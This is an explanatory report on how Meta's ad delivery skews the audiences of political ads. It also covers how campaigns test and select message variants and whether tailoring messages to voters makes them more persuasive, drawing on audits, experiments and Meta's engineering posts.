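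Delivery still leaned towards liberals for the ad with the hidden Sanders page and towards conservatives for the ad with the hidden Trump page. In the 2019 version of the study, reaching conservatives cost 1.5 times as much with the Sanders page as with the Trump page, and reaching liberals cost 1.2 times as much with the Trump page as with the Sanders page. In the 2021 version, which compares the cost of reaching the first 1,000 users, both ratios are 1.4.

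This is the best evidence that Facebook's system predicted an ad's political appeal before people reacted to it. It also means that two candidates could run the same ad about the same local issue and pay different prices because the ads link to different websites. Reactions may still add to the effect. In the week-long test, ads with a higher share of positive reactions cost less, though the comparison covers only a handful of ads.

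### The missing skew among donors

The researchers also used public donation records to build another pair of audiences from people who had given money to Trump, Sanders or other Democrats. They expected the skew to be at least as strong as among ordinary registered voters, because donors are more involved in politics, but they found no statistically significant difference between the audiences that the Trump, Sanders and neutral ads reached.

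The researchers suggested that Facebook might have lacked the information to predict which ads would interest these donors. That is possible, but it would be odd for Facebook to know less about active donors than about a random sample of North Carolina voters. The donor test was also smaller, with six ads instead of twelve, so it could have missed a modest skew. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that ad delivery sorts every audience by party.

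### Limits of the study and Facebook's reply

The researchers could measure only their own ads, and their accounts had little history. They tested ads about two of the best-known politicians in the country, whose supporters are probably easier to predict than those of a candidate for county commissioner. Facebook gave them only estimates of audience sizes. They also spent far less than a presidential campaign, although small budgets are typical of political ads on Facebook. Earlier research they cite found that 82% of such ads cost less than $100.

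The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The skew appeared again when they used a second account, when they varied the budget, and when they ran the Trump and Sanders ads separately so that the two were not bidding against each other. But they measured only who saw the ads and what that cost, not whether anyone voted differently.

In Northeastern University's *Facebook has already decided how you're going to vote*, Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne replied that it "should not come as a surprise" that ads about a candidate reach people in the candidate's party, because ads should be relevant to those who see them. He added that campaigns could always reach the audiences they wanted with the right targeting, objective and spending. Alan Mislove, one of the researchers, called this an oversimplification, because a system that optimises for relevance also optimises for Facebook's profits.

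The Sanders ad supports Osborne's point, since it reached almost 18,000 conservatives once the researchers targeted them directly. But "the right spending" can include a large price difference that a campaign may not know it is paying. Facebook did not break down an ad's viewers by political leaning, so a candidate who targeted a whole county could not easily find out that most of the viewers were already supporters. Mislove accepted that this might not matter for fundraising, where campaigns want to reach supporters. It matters much more for an ad meant to win over opponents. It also complicates A/B tests, since two variants aimed at the same audience may reach different kinds of people.

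### Broad audiences leave more to the platform

The study's main implication is that the broader the target audience, the more the platform decides who sees the ad. Suppose a campaign can afford to reach 20,000 people. If it uploads a list that matches 25,000 accounts, the platform decides which fifth to leave out. If it targets a state with 5 million users, the platform picks one person in 250. Rules against narrow targeting, such as those Google had just announced, limit the advertiser's control over who sees an ad but not the platform's.

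In Ali and colleagues' tests, the political skew in who saw an ad tended to be weaker in audiences with more than 10,000 daily users than in smaller ones. They suspected that a large group contains enough people of every political leaning whom the system rates as relevant, whereas in a small group the system soon runs out of conservatives who might be interested in a Sanders ad. It then either pauses showing the ad to conservatives or raises the price, while still showing it to liberals. A broad audience gives the platform more control over who sees an ad, but the platform may select people by something other than politics.

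The point has become more important since 2019, because Meta now often treats an advertiser's chosen interests as a suggestion. Ali and colleagues proposed that platforms turn off delivery optimisation for political ads, or at least let campaigns turn it off.

### Audits of real campaigns

In *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2023) analysed 81,549 ads that parties themselves had bought for the 2021 German federal election. The ads cost €9.8 million and produced more than 1.1 billion impressions. The researchers compared the ages and genders that the six main parties had targeted with those of the people who saw the ads. The far-right AfD reached about 13% more men than it had targeted. The Greens were the only party whose ads reached more women than intended. Most parties' viewers were younger than their target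 audience, while the AfD's were generally older.

The parties also got very different amounts of advertising for their money. The average ad produced 127 impressions per euro, but the AfD's ads averaged 203 and the Greens' only 36. The researchers suggest that the AfD's provocative subjects attract attention, which would help its ads in the auction, and that Green voters have higher incomes and may cost more to reach.

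Another possible reason is that the parties chose different objectives for their ads. An ad optimised for reach should get more impressions per euro than one optimised for sign-ups or donations, and Facebook's public archive does not show which objective an advertiser chose. A party could therefore look favoured because it chose objectives with cheaper impressions.

Bär and colleagues tried to account for the differences with a model that used what Meta publishes about each ad's targeting and content, along with features such as its timing. The model explained only 40% of the variation in impressions per euro. The AfD's ads did about 2% better than the model predicted and those of the FDP, a pro-business liberal party, about 10% better, which the researchers took as a possible sign of bias. But the party's name was one of the model's inputs, so the predictions probably already included much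 of any advantage a party had, which makes the 2% and 10% poor measures of bias. The unexplained 60% is more informative, because it shows how little outsiders can work out from the published data.

*The Cost of Reach* avoids some of these problems with an experiment on real party accounts. Working with three Dutch parties during the 2022 municipal elections, the researchers placed 135 ads with identical text, images, budgets and settings, aimed at nine audiences. Any difference in price therefore had to come from the audience or the party running the ad. The paper reports that one party paid 9% to 11% less per 1,000 users. The researchers had expected parties to pay less for audiences that suited them, but they did not always do so. Women, people aged 18 to 24 and people with less education cost more to reach, whichever party was advertising.

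The gap between the Dutch parties is much smaller than the 40% difference between the Trump and Sanders ads. This may be because an ad's content matters more than who placed it, but the countries, years and audiences were too different for a firm comparison.

The largest audit, *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026), draws on over 110,000 ads from 25 countries in the 2024 European Parliament elections. It compares the delivery of populist and other parties' ads that did not target one gender. Its measure is the share of viewers who were men minus the share who were women. After adjustment for the ad's content, timing, country and targeted ages, this gap was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties, or about three more men in every 100 viewers. Compared with centrist parties' ads, far-right ads leaned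 towards men and far-left ads towards women, by about 7 points each on the same measure.

If women generally cost more to reach, that could explain why men saw more political ads overall, but not why the gap depended on the party. The researchers think the models may have learned from past behaviour that men respond more to populist content, and then shown such ads to more men. They could not prove this because they ran no experiment and could not see whether parties had targeted particular interests or places. If a populist party aimed its ads at football fans, for example, the researchers would mistake the resulting skew towards men for an effect of the platform's delivery.

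Together these studies are strong evidence that delivery changes the audience for political ads. Ali and colleagues' experiments are the clearest evidence that an ad's political content is one reason for this. The European audits show similar patterns in real campaigns, without establishing how much of the difference in audience comes from the platform.

### Meta's system in 2026

Meta has rebuilt much of this system since those elections. Its models now select from far more ads and use much longer records of each user's behaviour.

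The system begins with retrieval, which narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand that might suit the user. Retrieval used to rely heavily on hand-written rules and allowed only limited personalisation. In December 2024 Meta described a replacement called Andromeda, which uses a large neural network and sorts ads into a kind of tree. The network follows the branches that look promising for a user and ignores the rest, so it does not have to score every ad. Meta reported that Andromeda improved ad quality by 8% for some groups of ads. Meta needed a system that could handle large numbers of new variants, because advertisers were already using its generative AI tools to make more than 15 million ads a month.

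An ad that fails at the retrieval stage never reaches the final comparison, so a higher bid in that comparison cannot help it. In principle, a voter could be in a campaign's target audience without the campaign's ad ever reaching the final comparison for that voter.

Larger models then rank the remaining ads. Meta explained in August 2026 that it now splits this work between two models. The first condenses a user's history, often thousands of clicks, views and purchases, into a set of numbers that the system stores. It does this in advance, without reference to any particular ad. When the user opens the app, a second, faster model combines the stored numbers with the user's latest activity and the details of each ad, and makes its predictions within milliseconds. It can give more weight to the parts of the history most relevant to each ad. A donation made months ago could count for more when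 the ad is a fundraising appeal than when it is for shoes.

The ranking models rely on GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, which Meta introduced in 2025. GEM is too large to score every ad in real time, so Meta mostly uses its predictions to train hundreds of smaller models that do. Meta wrote in November 2025 that it trains GEM on how people respond to ordinary posts as well as ads, along with details such as their age and location. GEM can also use what someone does on Instagram to improve predictions about them on Facebook. By August 2026, according to Meta, GEM had trillions of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and the computing power used to train it had grown fourfold in a year.

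Meta judges these changes by how much they increase clicks and conversions. A conversion is the result an advertiser pays for, such as a purchase or a sign-up. The company credited GEM with 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% more in Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of 2025. Rijo (2026) reports a much larger gain in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*, along with a 12% rise in how often people click on ads. Meta now uses a single model to make predictions everywhere it shows ads.

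### What is unknown about political ads

None of Meta's engineering posts discusses political advertising. The gains they report are averages over all kinds of ads, mostly for ordinary products, so they do not show whether a Senate candidate's donation appeals improved by the same amount. They also do not show whether ads became more persuasive, because Meta's models do not measure persuasion.

It is also unclear whether ad delivery now sorts voters by party more or less than it did in 2019. Better predictions could increase the sorting, since thousands of past actions will usually reveal a person's politics. But they could also reduce it, because a better model might identify conservatives who worry about medical bills and would stop to watch a Sanders ad, while a cruder one might predict a low click rate for all conservatives. Meta removed explicitly political targeting options in 2022,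 which changed what advertisers could select but may not have changed the data the delivery models learn from.

All the audits described here used ads that ran before Meta announced Andromeda or GEM. New evidence about Meta is unlikely to come from Europe, because the company no longer sells political ads in the EU. Someone could repeat the North Carolina test in the United States as long as Meta reports where an ad's viewers live and lets political advertisers upload lists of voters. In 2019 the test needed only twelve ads, each with a budget of $20 a day.

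## How message variants are produced, tested and selected

Campaigns rarely know in advance which version of an ad will do best, so they run several, move money to the ones that bring in the most clicks or donations, and base the next round of variants on the winners.

### A/B tests

A campaign can use an A/B test to test whether a donation ad works better with a photo of the candidate or a photo of a crowd. The campaign divides the audience at random into two groups and shows each the same ad with a different photo. If 3% of the group shown the candidate click and 4.5% of the group shown the crowd do, the crowd photo may be better, or the second group may happen to contain more people who click on ads.

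The more people see each ad, the easier it is to tell. With 200 people in each group, those rates mean six clicks against nine, and a gap that small could easily be luck. Researchers usually plan a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of people needed for each variant is then roughly:

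n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates, and 7.85 comes from the 80% and 5% standards. For rates of 3% and 4.5%, the formula gives about 2,500 people per variant. Showing each ad once to 2,500 people would cost about $125 in total at the price Allcott and colleagues estimated for presidential ads in 2020.

Testing many variants at once produces false winners. If 20 new variants are all as good as the original, and the campaign compares each of them with it at the 5% level, on average one will look significantly better or worse by chance. The top performer in a large batch also tends to do worse when the campaign runs it again, because its first result was partly luck.

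### Moving the budget during a test

An A/B test with equal groups spends half its money on the worse variant. A multi-armed bandit algorithm wastes less by shifting impressions towards the better-performing variant during the test. The name refers to a gambler at a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", who has to divide a limited number of coins between trying new machines and playing the one that has paid best so far.

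A common bandit method is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. It has four steps:

1. For each variant, work out which click rates are plausible given its clicks and impressions so far. The range is wide at first and narrows as results come in.
2. Before each impression, draw one click rate at random from each variant's range, with the more plausible rates more likely to come up.
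3. Show the variant with the higher draw.
4. Record whether the user clicked, update that variant's range and return to step 2.

Suppose the candidate photo (A) has had 3 clicks from 100 impressions and the crowd photo (B) has had 6 from 100. B looks better, but the ranges of plausible click rates overlap. If the algorithm draws 4% for A and 7% for B, it shows the next user B, but if it draws 6% for A and 5% for B, it shows A. If it started by treating every click rate as equally likely, B now has the higher draw about 83% of the time.

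| Total impressions | Variant A | Variant B | Chance that the next user sees B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 clicks from 100 | 6 clicks from 100 | 83% |
| 4,000 | 15 clicks from 500 | 158 clicks from 3,500 | 93% |

By the second row, the click rates have settled at 3% and 4.5%, and the ads have received 173 clicks in total. At those rates, an even split of the 4,000 impressions would have produced about 150 clicks.

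The campaign gets these extra clicks but learns less about variant A, which has had only 500 impressions. This hardly matters if the campaign just wants to run the better ad, but it does if it wants to know how much difference the photo makes. Bandits are also less reliable when results arrive slowly. If someone sees an ad on Monday and donates on Friday, the algorithm counts the impression as a failure until then and may move money away from a good ad.

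### Automatic combinations

A Facebook tool could turn 30 pieces of material into 6,250 combinations of one ad: ten pictures and five options each for the title, text, description and button (10 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5). A campaign can therefore produce a large number of variants in an afternoon.

Testing every combination separately, with 2,500 people for each, would take more than 15 million people. A practical system has to pool its results, so that every ad with a particular photo adds to the evidence about that photo, whatever the ad's title. Pooling works less well when the parts of an ad depend on each other, for example when a title makes sense with only one of the photos.

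A platform can also choose different combinations for different users. If younger users tend to click on videos and older users on photos, a system that predicts clicks will learn to show videos to younger users and photos to older ones. The campaign is then tailoring its ads by age, even though nobody on its staff decided to do so.

### The Trump campaign's variant counts

Donald Trump's 2016 campaign became famous for the number of variants it ran. Its digital director, Brad Parscale, told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the campaign tested more than 50,000 a day, according to the Benton Institute's *President Trump digital director says Facebook helped win the White House*. The Washington Post (2017) reported 40,000 to 60,000, citing an unnamed person familiar with the spending. The highest figure is 175,000, on the day of the final debate with Hillary Clinton.

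These figures appear to come from people in or close to the campaign, who had an interest in making the operation sound impressive. Facebook did not open its public archive of political ads until 2018, so outsiders cannot count the 2016 ads.

Many of the variants differed only trivially, although none of these accounts gives a number. Print & Promo, a trade site, quotes a *Wired* article in which the daily variants differed in format, subtitles and whether they were static or video, "among other small differences". A senior Republican aide said that the team started each day with 70 ads in each target state. If there were 15 target states, that would be 1,050 ads, and 50 versions of each would make more than 50,000. Most of the work was automated. Campaigns & Elections' *What Consultants Need to Know About Trump and Facebook* explains that the campaign connected its own technology to Facebook's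 ad system so it could place ads and measure their results in bulk.

The campaign could not have tested each of these variants properly. Showing each of 175,000 variants to 2,500 different people would take 437.5 million people, more than the population of the United States. Either most variants had too few impressions to give a reliable result, or the campaign pooled the results of similar ads.

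The debate-day ads also seem to have been mainly for fundraising. The Public Affairs Council's *Trump's and Sanders' Digital Victories* credits them to the campaign's social media fundraisers, whose leader, Gary Coby, called the method "A/B testing on steroids". The Anchorage Daily News' *Trump campaign's embrace of Facebook shows company's growing reach in elections* (2017) describes them as tailored to reach Trump's supporters. The 175,000 variants were therefore probably not different arguments, each aimed at a different kind of undecided voter.

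Trump's 2020 campaign is easier to check because by then the public archive kept a copy of each ad. But counting the ads in the archive can also overstate the number of different messages, since two ads may differ only in their buttons.

### Why campaigns optimise for clicks and donations

Clicks are convenient to optimise because they are fairly common and the platform records them at once. Donations are closer to what many campaigns want, but they are rarer, so comparing ads by donations takes a larger test. In the earlier example, detecting a 50% improvement in clicks took about 2,500 people per variant. Detecting a 50% improvement in donations, from 0.10% of the people who see the ad to 0.15%, takes about 78,000. A campaign may therefore choose its donation ads by clicks and hope that the people who click will give.

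Effects on votes are even harder to measure. Detecting a one-point change in an evenly split vote, from 50% to 51%, takes about 39,000 people in each group. The campaign would also have to ask them all how they voted, because the platform has no record of their votes.

Each round of ads starts from the last round's winners, so a campaign that selects for clicks will drift towards whatever its most responsive viewers click on. Those viewers are often committed supporters, so an angry ad that delights them could keep winning even if it puts off undecided voters.

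### When each variant reaches different people

An A/B test is a valid experiment only if the groups that see the variants are alike, and on Facebook they often are not. The platform randomly assigns users to be eligible for variant A or variant B, but its ad delivery system then selects which eligible users see the ad. The system makes separate predictions for each variant, so the two can reach different kinds of people. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

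In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) describe a 2018 test they ran for the City of Detroit to find out which messages attracted job applicants. They showed 14 ads to Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 who lived near the city. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw the ads for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for patrol officers. The gap was wider between two public service ads they used for comparison. Women made up 57.0% of viewers for an ad about school attendance and 50.8% for one about a police athletics league.

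These gaps are modest, but gender is one of the few characteristics that Facebook reports to advertisers. If the groups differed only in gender, the campaign could correct for it by weighting the results. Braun and Schwartz point out that the platform relies more on information that advertisers cannot see, such as what a user has read or bought, so the groups could differ in those ways even if their ages and genders matched.

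They also give an invented example in which the test picks the wrong ad. An advertiser compares an ad based on words with an ad based on numbers, using an audience of "poets" and "quants". Each ad's effect is the increase in the percentage of people who respond, compared with seeing no ad.

| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on poets | 12 points | 8 points |
| Effect on quants | 31 points | 29 points |
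| Quants' share of viewers | 42% | 74% |
| Average effect among viewers | 20 points | 24 points |

The words ad works better on both groups, but the numbers ad appears to win because the platform shows it mostly to quants, who respond strongly to either ad. If 57% of each ad's viewers had been quants, the words ad would have won by 23 points to 20. Statisticians call this a Simpson's reversal. The advertiser cannot detect it because the platform does not report who is a poet and who is a quant.

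If an ad platform shows one variant mostly to a candidate's supporters and a better one mostly to undecided voters, the first may get more clicks.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common the problem is. Three of the five authors are Meta employees and a fourth works there part-time, which gave them access to data that outsiders lack. They compared the audiences in 181,890 A/B tests on 14 characteristics, such as age and number of friends, and on 72 numbers that Meta's models use to summarise information about a user. In 22% of these comparisons, the averages for the two audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

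Some of these differences were deliberate, because many advertisers were testing different audiences or budgets. But differences remained in the 46,912 tests in which both variants had the same goal, target audience, budget and bidding. In tests optimised for conversions, 14.4% of comparisons passed the threshold, compared with 5.1% in tests optimised for awareness, which reach people more widely.

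Braun and Schwartz think that advertisers cannot switch divergent delivery off. Burtch and colleagues reply that advertisers can reduce it by choosing reach as the objective, fixing where the ads appear, limiting each person to about one impression and changing only the ad's content. They found no sign of imbalance in the three tests that met their strictest conditions, and very little in 17 others from the previous two years. This is encouraging, but few tests met the strictest conditions, so an ordinary advertiser's results still deserve suspicion. Burtch and colleagues also warn that no settings guarantee balanced groups. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on how the comments under a post affect its readers, followed their advice to optimise for reach.

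Burtch and colleagues also argue that divergent delivery is an intended feature of the tests. The tests measure which ad will bring more results when the platform delivers it normally, which is what advertisers usually want to know. This is a fair defence for a campaign choosing between two donation ads on Facebook, but not for one that takes the winner as proof of which message voters prefer and then puts that message on television. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, object to marketing studies that use these tools to compare ads, because the platforms do not assign the ads to people at random.

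Meta's "lift" tests, which compare showing an ad with showing none, avoid the problem for a single ad. The system determines who would have seen the ad, then withholds it from a random part of that audience. In 3,204 of these tests, only 0.16% of the comparisons passed the threshold. But separate lift tests of two ads do not make the ads comparable, because each result applies only to the people the platform chose for that ad.

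### Testing persuasion with surveys

A campaign can use a survey to test how persuasive its ads are before it buys any advertising. A survey firm recruits people online and randomly assigns each of them to watch either one of the campaign's ads or an unrelated video, for example about texting while driving. It then asks how they intend to vote. The groups should be alike, because no ad delivery system chooses who sees which video.

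In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed the full archive of these tests that one firm, Swayable, ran on candidate ads in the 2018 and 2020 elections. The archive covers 146 experiments on 617 ads from 51 campaigns, with over 500,000 respondents. Because the campaigns could not hold back disappointing results, it gives a more representative picture than published studies alone. This kind of testing has become common. Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 most competitive House races in 2018 and in 20 of the 36 most competitive in 2022.

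Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers converted the answers to a 100-point scale.

| Elections | Average effect of an ad | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The last column shows how much the ads' effects varied after the researchers removed the variation expected from chance. In the presidential race, an ad one standard deviation above average had an effect of about 1.1 points, compared with 0.8 for the average ad. Across the three settings, the standard deviation was about half the average effect, so ads were commonly 50% more or less effective than average. The evidence that ads differed is weakest for the lower-level races of 2020, where the researchers could not quite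 rule out that every ad had the same effect on vote choice.

With differences this small, a single test cannot reliably identify the best ad. If respondents only said which candidate they would vote for, distinguishing an ad with a 1.1-point effect from one with a 0.8-point effect would take more than 400,000 people per ad. Swayable's presidential tests had about 700. The 0-to-10 scale and adjusting for people's existing political views both reduce the number needed, but it remains far above 700. A noisy test is still useful, because the ad with the highest score is more likely to be good than an ad picked at random.

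Theories about persuasion did not offer a reliable alternative to testing. Research assistants coded the ads for features that academics and consultants consider important, including tone, emotion, the speaker and the use of facts. Features associated with larger effects in one set of elections usually did not show the same association in another. Hewitt and colleagues made 39 comparisons across elections and found only one consistent, statistically significant pattern. In both 2020 settings, "pushier" ads, which told viewers more forcefully what to do or think, did more to improve opinions of the candidate. The pattern did not hold for vote choice, and pushiness was among the features the coders agreed on least.

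The researchers may have missed general rules, because they could not vary one feature at a time and may not have coded the features that matter. But nobody has yet found a rule, such as "attack ads work best", that a campaign could rely on instead of testing.

### Why testing favours rich campaigns

Testing an ad costs the same whether a campaign spends $1 million or $5 million showing it, so campaigns with more to spend gain more from testing. Hewitt and colleagues estimated this advantage by simulating a Senate race. They assumed that untested ads win one vote for every $200, that an ad costs $15,000 to make and that each survey respondent costs $2.50.

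At $200 a vote, a campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing and about 1,600 more with it. A campaign with $5 million would win 25,000 votes without testing and about 15,200 more with it. Five times the budget therefore brings almost ten times the benefit from testing. For the budgets studied, which started at $500,000, the best plan was to spend about 10% to 13% on making and testing alternative ads.

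The simulation assumes that all ads' effects shrink by the same proportion when the ads run outside the survey. As far as the researchers know, nobody has tested this. Respondents answered immediately after watching, and the ad with the largest immediate effect could also be the one people forget soonest. All the ads supported Democrats or opposed Republicans, so the results may not apply to Republican campaigns. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, although the academics among the other four were free to publish whatever they found.

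A campaign can also lose the benefit of a survey test once it starts advertising. If it uploads the most persuasive ad alongside several others and sets the platform to optimise for clicks, the platform may spend most of the budget on a different ad.

### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

Generative AI, including the tools that Meta offers its advertisers, has made variants much cheaper to produce. At the prices in the Senate simulation, making 20 ads costs $300,000, and testing each of them on 1,000 people adds $50,000. If AI removed most of the production cost, small campaigns could afford to compare many more ads, though they would still need as many respondents for each ad.

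Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). This was still less than 2% of the $12 billion or more that political advertisers spent on the midterms. In October, Dale Leal (2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*) called the spending up to that point "a drop in the bucket".

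The $187 million does not measure microtargeting. It appears to continue a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which had found about $20 million by May and just under $80 million by early September. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the count combines broadcast television, streaming television and digital ads, using AdImpact's estimates of what each ad cost to run. It includes the full estimated cost of a state-wide television ad with one AI-made scene, even though every viewer sees the same thing.

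The average cost also points to large audiences. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that campaigns had spent $137 million on 220 videos by 11 October. That is more than $620,000 per video, far more than a campaign would normally spend showing one variant to a narrow group. One of the best-known ads, from Texas Republican Ken Paxton's Senate campaign, showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon. Other campaigns used AI for routine images, such as a handshake that would once have come from stock footage.

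The count probably misses much of the AI use that matters most for testing and tailoring. The project's researchers look for disclaimers, news reports and visible signs of AI, and most of the ads they found carried no disclaimer. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, says in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the researchers can catch obvious deepfakes but miss subtler uses. If a campaign had a chatbot write 50 headlines for the same donation ad, they would be unlikely to notice.

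## Whether matching the message to the voter makes it more persuasive

A campaign that has tested several messages can show everyone the best one overall, or show each group of voters the one that works best on that group. Tailoring is worthwhile only if it wins more support than showing everyone the best single message. Many experiments instead compare tailored messages with a random message or one meant for a different kind of person. Those are easier to beat, so the results overstate what a campaign would gain from tailoring.

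### When tailoring can help

Suppose half of a town's voters rent their homes and half own them, and a candidate has one message about rents and another about property tax. The invented numbers below are the percentage points of support that each message adds.

| | Rent message | Tax message |
|---|---|---|
| Renters | 3 | 1 |
| Homeowners | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 |

The rent message is the best single choice, with an average effect of 2 points. If the campaign shows the rent message to renters and the tax message to homeowners, the average rises to 2.5 points. The gain from tailoring is therefore:

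2.5 (each group's best message) − 2 (the best single message) = 0.5 points

Tailoring helps here only because renters and homeowners respond best to different messages. If the rent message added 2 points among homeowners and the tax message added 1, renters would still respond more strongly than homeowners, but the rent message would be best for both groups and tailoring would gain nothing. The gain also shrinks when one group is much larger than the other. If renters made up 90% of the town, the rent message alone would add 2.8 points and tailoring would add 2.9.

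The same tailored ads look better against a weaker comparison. Picking each voter's message at random would add 1.75 points on average, 0.75 less than tailoring. Giving every voter the wrong message would add 1 point, so tailoring beats it by 1.5, three times its gain over the best single message. A campaign that misjudges which group wants which message would add only that 1 point, less than if it had sent everyone the rent message.

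### Personality-matched ads on Facebook

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from ads for ordinary products. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether ads sell more when they suit the viewer's personality. Facebook did not let advertisers target by personality, so the researchers used a database of personality questionnaires to find likes associated with a trait, such as "Stargate" for introverts and "Making People Laugh" for extraverts, and targeted users with those likes.

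In the first study, researchers advertised a British beauty retailer to 3.1 million women for a week. They made some ads for introverts and others for extraverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. Women who saw a matched ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one, although purchases were rare in both groups, at about 15 and 10 per 100,000 women. Matched ads got no more clicks than mismatched ads, so a campaign that judged its ads by clicks would have missed the difference in purchases.

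The second study advertised a crossword app to 84,176 people and matched the ads to their openness, a preference for novelty over convention. People who saw a matched ad were 1.31 times as likely to install the app.

Both figures compare matched ads with mismatched ones. The paper also gives the counts for each audience, so readers can compare matching with the best single ad. The table shows purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached.

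| Audience | Matched ad | Mismatched ad |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts, beauty retailer | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts, beauty retailer | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness, crossword app | 956 | 415 |
| High openness, crossword app | 478 | 537 |

If the beauty retailer had shown the introverts' ads to everyone, it would have made about 13.6 sales per 100,000 women. Matching made about 15.1, or 11% more, which is a much smaller gain than 54%. The 11% also depends on a difference among extraverts, 117 purchases against 90, that is not statistically significant. The crossword app gained nothing from matching. The ad for people low in openness did much better than the other ad with its intended audience and at least as well with people high in openness, so the company could have shown it to everyone.

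In a third study, researchers promoted a puzzle game to a single audience they judged to be introverted. An ad about winding down after a hard day led to about 1.2 times as many installs per person as the company's usual ad, which promised "intense action". With only one audience, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from suiting the ad to introverts and how much from it being a better ad. Matz and colleagues report further analysis suggesting that general appeal was not the whole explanation.

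Critics also object that divergent delivery, rather than the match, may explain some of the extra sales. Matz and colleagues found that their results held after they controlled for age, and in the crossword study for gender too, though Facebook's models use far more information than this. *Reply to Sharp et al* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2018) also rejects a separate criticism that the findings refute psychological targeting, and maintains that the effects are robust.

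Zarouali and colleagues (2020) tested personality matching with political ads. According to Jacobs-Harukawa's *Does Microtargeting Work?*, an algorithm labelled participants as introverts or extraverts, and ads that matched the label had a stronger effect than mismatched ads. This extends the finding to politics, but the comparison doesn't show whether one good ad for everybody would have worked as well.

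### Using a model to assign ads

Ben Tappin and four colleagues (2023) directly compared matched ads with the best single ad. According to MIT News' *Study*, they ran two imaginary campaigns in 2022, one for the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and one for universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched a randomly assigned video ad or saw only basic information about the policy. A machine-learning model then used their answers to identify which ad worked best on which kinds of people. In the second phase, over 5,000 new participants saw a random ad, the ad that worked best overall, an ad the model picked for them, or no ad.

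In a study by David Rand and colleagues, matching ads to one voter trait, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. Matching on as many as four traits did no better than one. Rand concluded that targeting is often a good idea but "clearly not mind control".

The advantage of matching was much larger for the immigration bill than for basic income. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, matched ads for the immigration bill were more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that random and optimised ads for basic income both moved opinion. One possible reason for the difference is that immigration divides the parties, so Democrats and Republicans may rank the arguments differently, whereas basic income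 has some appeal in both.

There are two likely explanations for why extra traits added nothing. Party, or whichever trait the model used, may account for most of the difference in how people respond. Or the finer differences may be real but too hard to learn from the small groups created by dividing voters by several traits. Either way, a campaign could get the benefit without the thousands of data points per voter that Cambridge Analytica advertised.

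The researchers also simulated a campaign that wanted to move people to the left and could choose a different issue for each person. Matching clearly beat untested ads, but they found no evidence that it beat a single, well-tested ad, so most of the benefit in this setting came from testing.

Jacobs-Harukawa used a similar method with real ads on 28 October 2020, six days before the presidential election. About 1,400 people each saw one of five anti-Biden ads from Donald Trump's campaign, chosen at random. The ads covered subjects such as gun rights, veterans and Hunter Biden. Jacobs-Harukawa then trained a random forest on their answers to predict how a person would feel about Joe Biden after each ad, based on nine characteristics including age, race and party. Another 845 people each saw the ad that the model predicted would leave them with the lowest opinion of Biden.

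Matching made no significant difference on average, or among Democrats or Republicans separately. The exception was the 586 people who identified with neither party and had not yet voted. Among them, matching raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 points and cut the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points. Jacobs-Harukawa calculated that a drop of that size among unaligned voters would have changed the result in Arizona.

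These effects are suspiciously large. The presidential ads that Hewitt and colleagues studied had an average effect of only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, even compared with seeing no political ad. Only two of the nine main estimates were statistically significant, and the one for vote intention was no longer significant when Jacobs-Harukawa used a different statistical model. Participants were also not randomly assigned to the two groups, which took the survey one after the other, although the groups were less than an hour apart and looked alike on the traits measured.

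The experiment compared matched ads with a random ad, so it did not test what the best single ad would have achieved. Jacobs-Harukawa estimated that 98% of the effect among unaligned voters came from better matching and only 2% from showing the stronger ads more often, which suggests that matching would have kept some advantage over that ad. However, a large study by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found that the effects of presidential campaign ads vary little from person to person or from ad to ad, which would leave little room for any matching system to improve persuasion.

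### Messages written by language models

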